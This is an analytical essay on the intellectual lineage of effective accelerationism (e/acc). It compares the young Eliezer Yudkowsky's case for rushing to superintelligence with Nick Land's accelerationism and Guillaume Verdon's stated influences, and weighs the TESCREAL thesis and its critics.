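Between 1996 and 2000, Yudkowsky wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible and was ready to fight any law that got in the way. The founders of e/acc wanted much the same in 2022. They might have taken the idea from him, taken it from a source he also used, or reached it by themselves. Comparing their reasons as well as their conclusions helps to tell these possibilities apart. The comparison includes Land because e/acc's founders could have learned from him instead.

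| | Yudkowsky, 1996–2000 | Land | E/acc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why speed is good | A superintelligence will find out what is right, and nanotechnology may destroy the world first | Intelligence needs no purpose beyond its own growth | Growth spreads life and consciousness and makes people better off |
| What drives the process | Programmers, then an AI that improves itself | The loop between commerce and technology | Thermodynamics, working through life and markets |
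| Whether people can steer it | A small group can, until the AI takes over | No, but they can go along with it | They can't stop it, but they can influence it |
| Role of markets | They supply money and useful tools | They are already a form of intelligence | They are a form of intelligence, and they keep AI useful to people |
| Fate of humans | Unknown: they may become superintelligent or die | They don't survive | They merge with machines, live beside them or fade out |
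| Risk of extinction | High from nanotechnology, and acceptable from AI | Expected, and no reason to stop | Close to zero from AI |
| Regulation | Fight it or evade it | It holds capital back | None for now |

### Similar advice, different reasons

The early Yudkowsky and e/acc agree most closely about speed and regulation, but they also agree that intelligent life needn't be biological. Truthdig quotes Verdon's aim to "minimize existential risk to life itself, as a whole", which he contrasts with effective altruists' concern for humans in particular. By this standard, conscious machines could replace us without causing an existential catastrophe. Yudkowsky took a similar view in 1998, when he asked whether it would be so horrible for humanity to die giving birth to something greater.

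But Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he thought the world was in great danger, whereas Verdon wants speed because he thinks AI poses hardly any danger. If physicists had proved in 1999 that nanoweapons were impossible, Yudkowsky would have lost one of his two main reasons for speed, but e/acc doesn't depend on nanoweapons. Proof that superintelligence had a 30 percent chance of killing everyone would badly damage the case for e/acc, but the young Yudkowsky said that such a figure would hardly affect his dedication.

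They also disagree about who should act. Yudkowsky planned for one team to build a superintelligence that would then keep the peace worldwide. Verdon dreads this kind of outcome. In an interview published in July 2026 on the podcast *Manifold*, the physicist Steve Hsu asked him for his nightmare scenario. Verdon described a world government that controls a single dominant AI, and said he would rather die than let it happen. If he had read *The Plan to Singularity* in 2022, he would probably have found it at least as alarming as anything effective altruists were proposing.

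Verdon's view of whether people can steer the process is less clear. He told Hsu that people don't have "the power to stop progress", but also that the world is "way more steerable than you think". Both can be true if people can choose between technologies, as he did when he gave up quantum computing to design a new kind of AI chip, but can't halt technology as a whole. But he also warned that people worried about AI could set up a regime that stifles progress, which would be impossible if progress were unstoppable.

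Land gives people a much smaller role. In October 2025 he told Sobchak, "You can't command the process, but you can move with it" (*In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*). He added that acceleration "isn't progress" and called it a kind of entropy with speed attached. When the philosopher Vincent Lê said that asking whether someone is *for* acceleration misses the point, Land agreed completely. Verdon is plainly for acceleration. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes his boast that e/acc is building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". Verdon and the young Yudkowsky both wanted to persuade people to help, and in this respect they are closer to each other than to Land.

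### Verdon's stated influences

Verdon told Hsu how e/acc began. He was working on secret projects at Google X, a research lab, and felt he couldn't speak or even think freely. During the isolation of the pandemic, he opened an anonymous account so that people would judge his ideas without knowing his job or status. He and Bayeslord wrote their "Notes on e/acc principles and tenets" during what he called his last two weeks of vacation before starting his company, Extropic.

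Most of the influences Verdon named are scientists. He admires the physicists Richard Feynman and Stephen Wolfram, and he cited Ronald Fisher's theorem about variation. He drew most heavily on the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who holds that living things survive by predicting their surroundings and avoiding surprises. He is now working with people from Friston's lab on papers that would set out e/acc more formally.

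In 2022 the founders had based their argument on Jeremy England's theory of how life arose, which Verdon didn't mention to Hsu. Verdon may see Friston's theory as adding to England's rather than replacing it, but he draws the same conclusion from it, that civilization should capture as much energy as it can. This makes it less likely that he arrived at the conclusion by following the physics. It also isn't clear that Friston's theory supports the conclusion. In that theory, organisms minimize a statistical quantity called free energy, which is a measure of surprise, whereas Verdon wants civilization to maximize its supply of free energy in the ordinary physical sense.

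Effective accelerationism's argument from physics didn't come from Yudkowsky or Land. Yudkowsky had based his case for speed on ethics and the danger of war, and Land had based his on the history of capitalism.

Verdon acknowledged Land, saying "I'm Landian" in the sense that he believes capitalism is "literally equivalent to an artificial intelligence algorithm". He didn't mention the extropians, and he named Yudkowsky only to say that his office was nearby. This is weak evidence against their influence, since people often forget where they first came across an idea, and Hsu didn't ask him about the extropians or Yudkowsky.

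### Descent from Land

Verdon's remark is testimony, though he made it four years after e/acc began. The evidence from 2022 is mostly verbal. The founders' notes contain the phrase "technocapital singularity", which Land had used in "Meltdown". Two people might independently call the market intelligent, as Land and Damien Sullivan did in the 1990s, but they are unlikely to invent the same odd phrase. The "/acc" in the name follows the labels that Land's readers had been giving one another for years. Truthdig also quotes Verdon as saying that e/acc adds "pinches of cosmism to the basic accelerationist framework". (Cosmism is the hope that humans and their machines will spread through space and redesign whole galaxies.)

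Verdon also constantly uses the CCRU's word "hyperstition", and not only to complain about pessimists. He described his own career to Hsu as hyperstition, saying he had talked about having more control over the world until he had it.

None of this proves that the founders had studied Land's books. By 2022 people on Twitter had been repeating his phrases for a decade, so the founders could have picked them up secondhand. That would still count as descent, because the phrases originated with Land.

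Land's influence on Marc Andreessen is better documented. Chicago Booth's *Is Silicon Valley Turning Fascist?* points out that Andreessen's manifesto credits Land by name for the phrase "techno-capital machine". Andreessen has also called Land his favorite philosopher, according to a *New Yorker* article republished by Kritik Bakis.

But the people who borrowed from Land left out his main conclusion, that those who accelerate die too. Matt Southey, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on Land, told Hsu on an earlier episode of *Manifold*, in March 2026, that Land and e/acc both describe a feedback loop between capitalism and technology, but e/acc wants it to run "for the benefit of humans". This fits Andreessen better than Verdon, who told Hsu that humans who stay as they are will gradually become less fit and die out. Verdon thought others would change their genes quickly or merge with machines,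 while some machines would have no connection to humans at all, and he said he was at peace with all of these outcomes. Still, his slogan, "accelerate or die", presents acceleration as a way to survive, which Land does not.

Breland (2024), in *Merchants of Death*, traces e/acc to Land but notes that its supporters distance themselves from him. They have good reasons to, including his views on race and democracy, so this is weak evidence against his influence.

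Land has expressed support for e/acc. According to *The New Yorker*, the founder of a hedge fund flew him to San Francisco in February 2026 to meet people in the technology industry, and he was thrilled by what they were building. At a party in his honor, employees of leading AI companies asked him what would happen next. The musician Grimes asked whether people could direct the machines toward human ends, and Land predicted that AI would persuade her that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful". That answer would do little to reassure someone who supports e/acc in the hope of cures and longer lives.

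That visit came too late to have shaped e/acc's founding ideas. The vocabulary and the footnote about Land in the 2022 notes are better evidence. Together with Verdon's remark, they make it likely that e/acc's language and its belief that capitalism is a kind of intelligence come from Land.

### Common ancestry and TESCREAL

In 2023 the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru proposed a broader lineage and coined the acronym TESCREAL for it: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is one of our most important moral tasks, since most people who will ever live may live then. Torres and Gebru argue that these movements grew out of one another and together started the race to build AGI. *P(doom)*, a student newspaper article (Mathur, 2026), reports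 their claim that people inside the movements are too immersed to notice the assumptions they share.

Torres applied the idea to e/acc in Truthdig that December, calling its quarrel with effective altruism a "family dispute". Both sides want humanity or its successors to settle other galaxies and use vastly more energy, and both regard stagnation as dangerous. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, fears that stagnation could raise the risk of extinction, and Verdon writes that it is "far more dangerous than growth". The two sides mainly disagree about whether AGI is likely to kill everyone.

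Torres considers e/acc an updated version of extropianism and compares Andreessen's manifesto with the extropians' "proactionary principle". Under this principle, anyone deciding whether to develop a technology should also count the harm of *not* developing it. A regulator considering a new vaccine, for example, should count the people who will die of the disease during testing. Andreessen makes the same argument when he says that slowing AI down will cause deaths.

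Yudkowsky clearly shares the extropian ancestry. He argued on the extropian mailing list with Bostrom and Hanson, among others, and these two later helped to shape effective altruism and the rationalist community. Torres also quotes the Singularity Institute's early mission, "to accelerate toward artificial intelligence".

The evidence connecting e/acc to the extropians is weaker. The strongest evidence is the name of Verdon's company, Extropic. But the extropians chose "extropy" as an opposite of entropy, and Verdon designs computers based on thermodynamics, so he might have come up with the word himself. He might also have met it through Land, who wrote a blog post called "Extropy". The name makes some contact with extropian language likely, but it doesn't show where Verdon found the word or whether he adopted any extropian ideas.

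Verdon doesn't sound like an extropian when he talks about immortality. Max More and his friends hoped to live forever. Verdon told Hsu that he would gladly upload his mind but doesn't need to live forever. He argued that if immortality were the best evolutionary strategy, we would already have it. Max More would surely have replied that evolution doesn't select for what is good for us.

The founders also wrote in their notes that e/acc differs from transhumanism because it has no allegiance to biology. As Torres points out, most transhumanists have no such allegiance either. Many extropians looked forward to uploading themselves into computers, so anyone who knew their writing well would probably not have made this mistake.

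E/acc could also have inherited extropian ideas through Land, if he learned from the extropians. Jules Evans calls Land's accelerationism the "British cousin" of extropianism, because both worshiped technology and markets and expected a sudden leap beyond the human. But Evans is describing a likeness, which could also come from Land and the extropians having read some of the same works.

### Objections to the TESCREAL thesis

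James Hughes, a sociologist and longtime transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh compared the thesis to a conspiracy theory in 2023. They objected that it overlooks the many transhumanists on the left, including Hughes, who favors strong government and a generous welfare state. The objection weakens Torres's description of the whole tradition as "hyper-capitalist", but it doesn't affect the evidence that particular extropians later became important in AI safety.

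The thesis may also be too broad to be informative. Torres puts Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide ban on advanced AI, in the same family as Verdon, who wants no ban at all. If a group can contain people with opposite views on the most important question, it isn't obvious what we learn by placing someone in it. Torres can reply that Catholics and Protestants fought for over a century and still have a common origin, which helps explain why they cared about the same questions. That is a fair answer, but historians know about that common origin from records, whereas Torres's evidence for e/acc is mostly a list of shared beliefs.

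Torres also exaggerates how alike the two sides' goals are. Both want to maximize something, as Torres says, but e/acc measures progress by energy and longtermists measure it by how good lives are. MacAskill, whom Torres quotes, wants civilization to be big only "if future civilization will be good enough". A longtermist would therefore see no value in a galaxy of factories run by machines that feel nothing, however high it ranked on the Kardashev scale.

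The most heated objection is that the thesis relies on guilt by association. In a 2024 paper, Torres and Gebru trace the bundle back to early twentieth-century eugenics, whose supporters wanted to improve the human race by controlling who had children. The connection is real, because Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But an idea isn't wrong because of who held it first. Ronald Fisher was also a prominent eugenicist, and that has no bearing on whether the theorem Verdon cites is true.

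Torres and Gebru reply that they are describing attitudes that have survived, such as ranking people by intelligence. They could cite Verdon's conversation with Hsu, who co-founded a company that tests embryos and boasted of producing the first baby selected in this way. Verdon said he was a big fan and suggested engineering people to suit the gravity on Mars. He said this himself, so the charge of guilt by association doesn't hold in his case. Whether this should be called "eugenics" is a separate question. Parents who choose a healthy embryo aren't doing what governments did when they sterilized people by force, so a critic has to explain what is wrong with the choice rather than rely on the word.

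The TESCREAL thesis is therefore a good guide to how ideas passed from the extropians to Yudkowsky and then to effective altruism. For e/acc, it mainly shows a resemblance, and a company name that suggests some contact.

### Direct descent from Yudkowsky

The most specific evidence for direct descent concerns the programmer George Hotz. The bookmarking site Upcarta lists Yudkowsky's *Staring into the Singularity* in a collection called "Five links that shaped how I think", which it attributes to Hotz and dates to July 4, 2023. So the essay still had admirers more than twenty years after Yudkowsky began to change his mind.

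Hotz is close to e/acc. He shares its enthusiasm for open AI and its distrust of central control, and he debated Yudkowsky in public a few weeks after the list appeared. But he wasn't one of the movement's four founders, who had launched it more than a year before the list. At most, the list is evidence that one sympathizer learned something from the young Yudkowsky. A similar list from Verdon or Bayeslord would be much stronger evidence of a shared lineage.

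Verdon's own views count against direct descent. He agrees with the advice to hurry in *Staring into the Singularity* but rejects the essay's best-known argument for it, that AIs designing their own chips would reach each doubling sooner than the last. He told Hsu that people who expected an AI to improve itself overnight didn't understand the physical limits on computation. He compared the Singularity to the edge of a black hole, which looks like a break in space to someone far away but feels smooth to someone falling through it. He expects AI to seem to pass human intelligence just as smoothly.

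Yudkowsky may have influenced e/acc less directly, through the AI industry. One of Hsu's colleagues reminded Verdon that Sam Altman had given Yudkowsky some credit for the progress of AI. Verdon agreed that the "doomers" had "sort of spawned the current market cycle". He thought their vivid descriptions of human-level AI had convinced the heads of AI labs that it would be an enormously valuable product, and had supplied the labs with clever people eager to work on it. If so, Yudkowsky helped create the boom that e/acc celebrates, though that would not make him a source of its doctrine.

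### Reaction

Verdon was clearest about what he opposed. He told Hsu that the name e/acc is "in response to EA". He said that when he arrived in the Bay Area, fear of AI was the only ideology there and "Every AI lab was a doomer lab". That was his impression, but he was exaggerating, since Meta had a large lab whose chief scientist dismissed such fears. Lonsdale likewise says in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* that Verdon started e/acc as a "cultural counterforce" to doomers and to people who want economies to stop growing.

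He also explained that he took such an extreme position because of Twitter's algorithm. It rewarded posts that people violently agreed or disagreed with, so he thought every debate ended up with a crowd at each end. Even if his own opinions lay somewhere in between, he decided he had "to take the antipodal point to the current mode". He invented the character Beff Jezos to do this, and found that a hundred short posts a day reached far more people than one careful post.

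This is unusually good evidence, because Verdon is describing how he chose his position. It also fits The New Atlantis's remark at the time that e/acc was surer of what it opposed than of what it supported. Verdon admitted to the magazine that his first announcement was partly a joke. He has since told Hsu that he used to want no central control at all but now thinks some balance is necessary. He can imagine some regulation of AI, though he opposes every current proposal.

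Reaction against effective altruism best explains e/acc's choice of opponents, its hostility to regulation and its confidence that AI won't kill everyone. It doesn't explain why e/acc appeals to thermodynamics, since someone could oppose effective altruists without mentioning entropy.

Opposition to Yudkowsky's present views may also explain why e/acc resembles the early Yudkowsky. In 1999 he said that AI should go fast and governments should stay out of the way, and he has since reversed both views. Anyone who sets out to contradict his present views will probably end up at his old ones, even without having read anything he wrote before 2000.

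If this is right, the early Yudkowsky and e/acc should agree where Yudkowsky later reversed himself and differ elsewhere. They roughly do. They agree about speed and regulation, but the young Yudkowsky expected a sudden takeoff, and he still thinks a single AI could quickly overpower everyone. Verdon denies this, as someone opposing the present Yudkowsky would.

Yudkowsky's fullest comments on his younger self date from 2008, so they can't show whether he sees that younger self in e/acc. Some people who share his current views see a likeness between those views and e/acc. When someone on Twitter asked for a version of e/acc that excluded nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI warfare and surveillance, Rob Bensinger, who works at Yudkowsky's institute, replied that the word for this was "doomer". Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days during the dispute over Altman, said he was "basically e/acc"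 about everything except building human-level AI. The comparison is reasonable, because Yudkowsky never gave up his enthusiasm for most other technology. He got much of that enthusiasm from the science fiction and popular science he read as a boy, and many people who later joined e/acc could have got theirs from the same sources.
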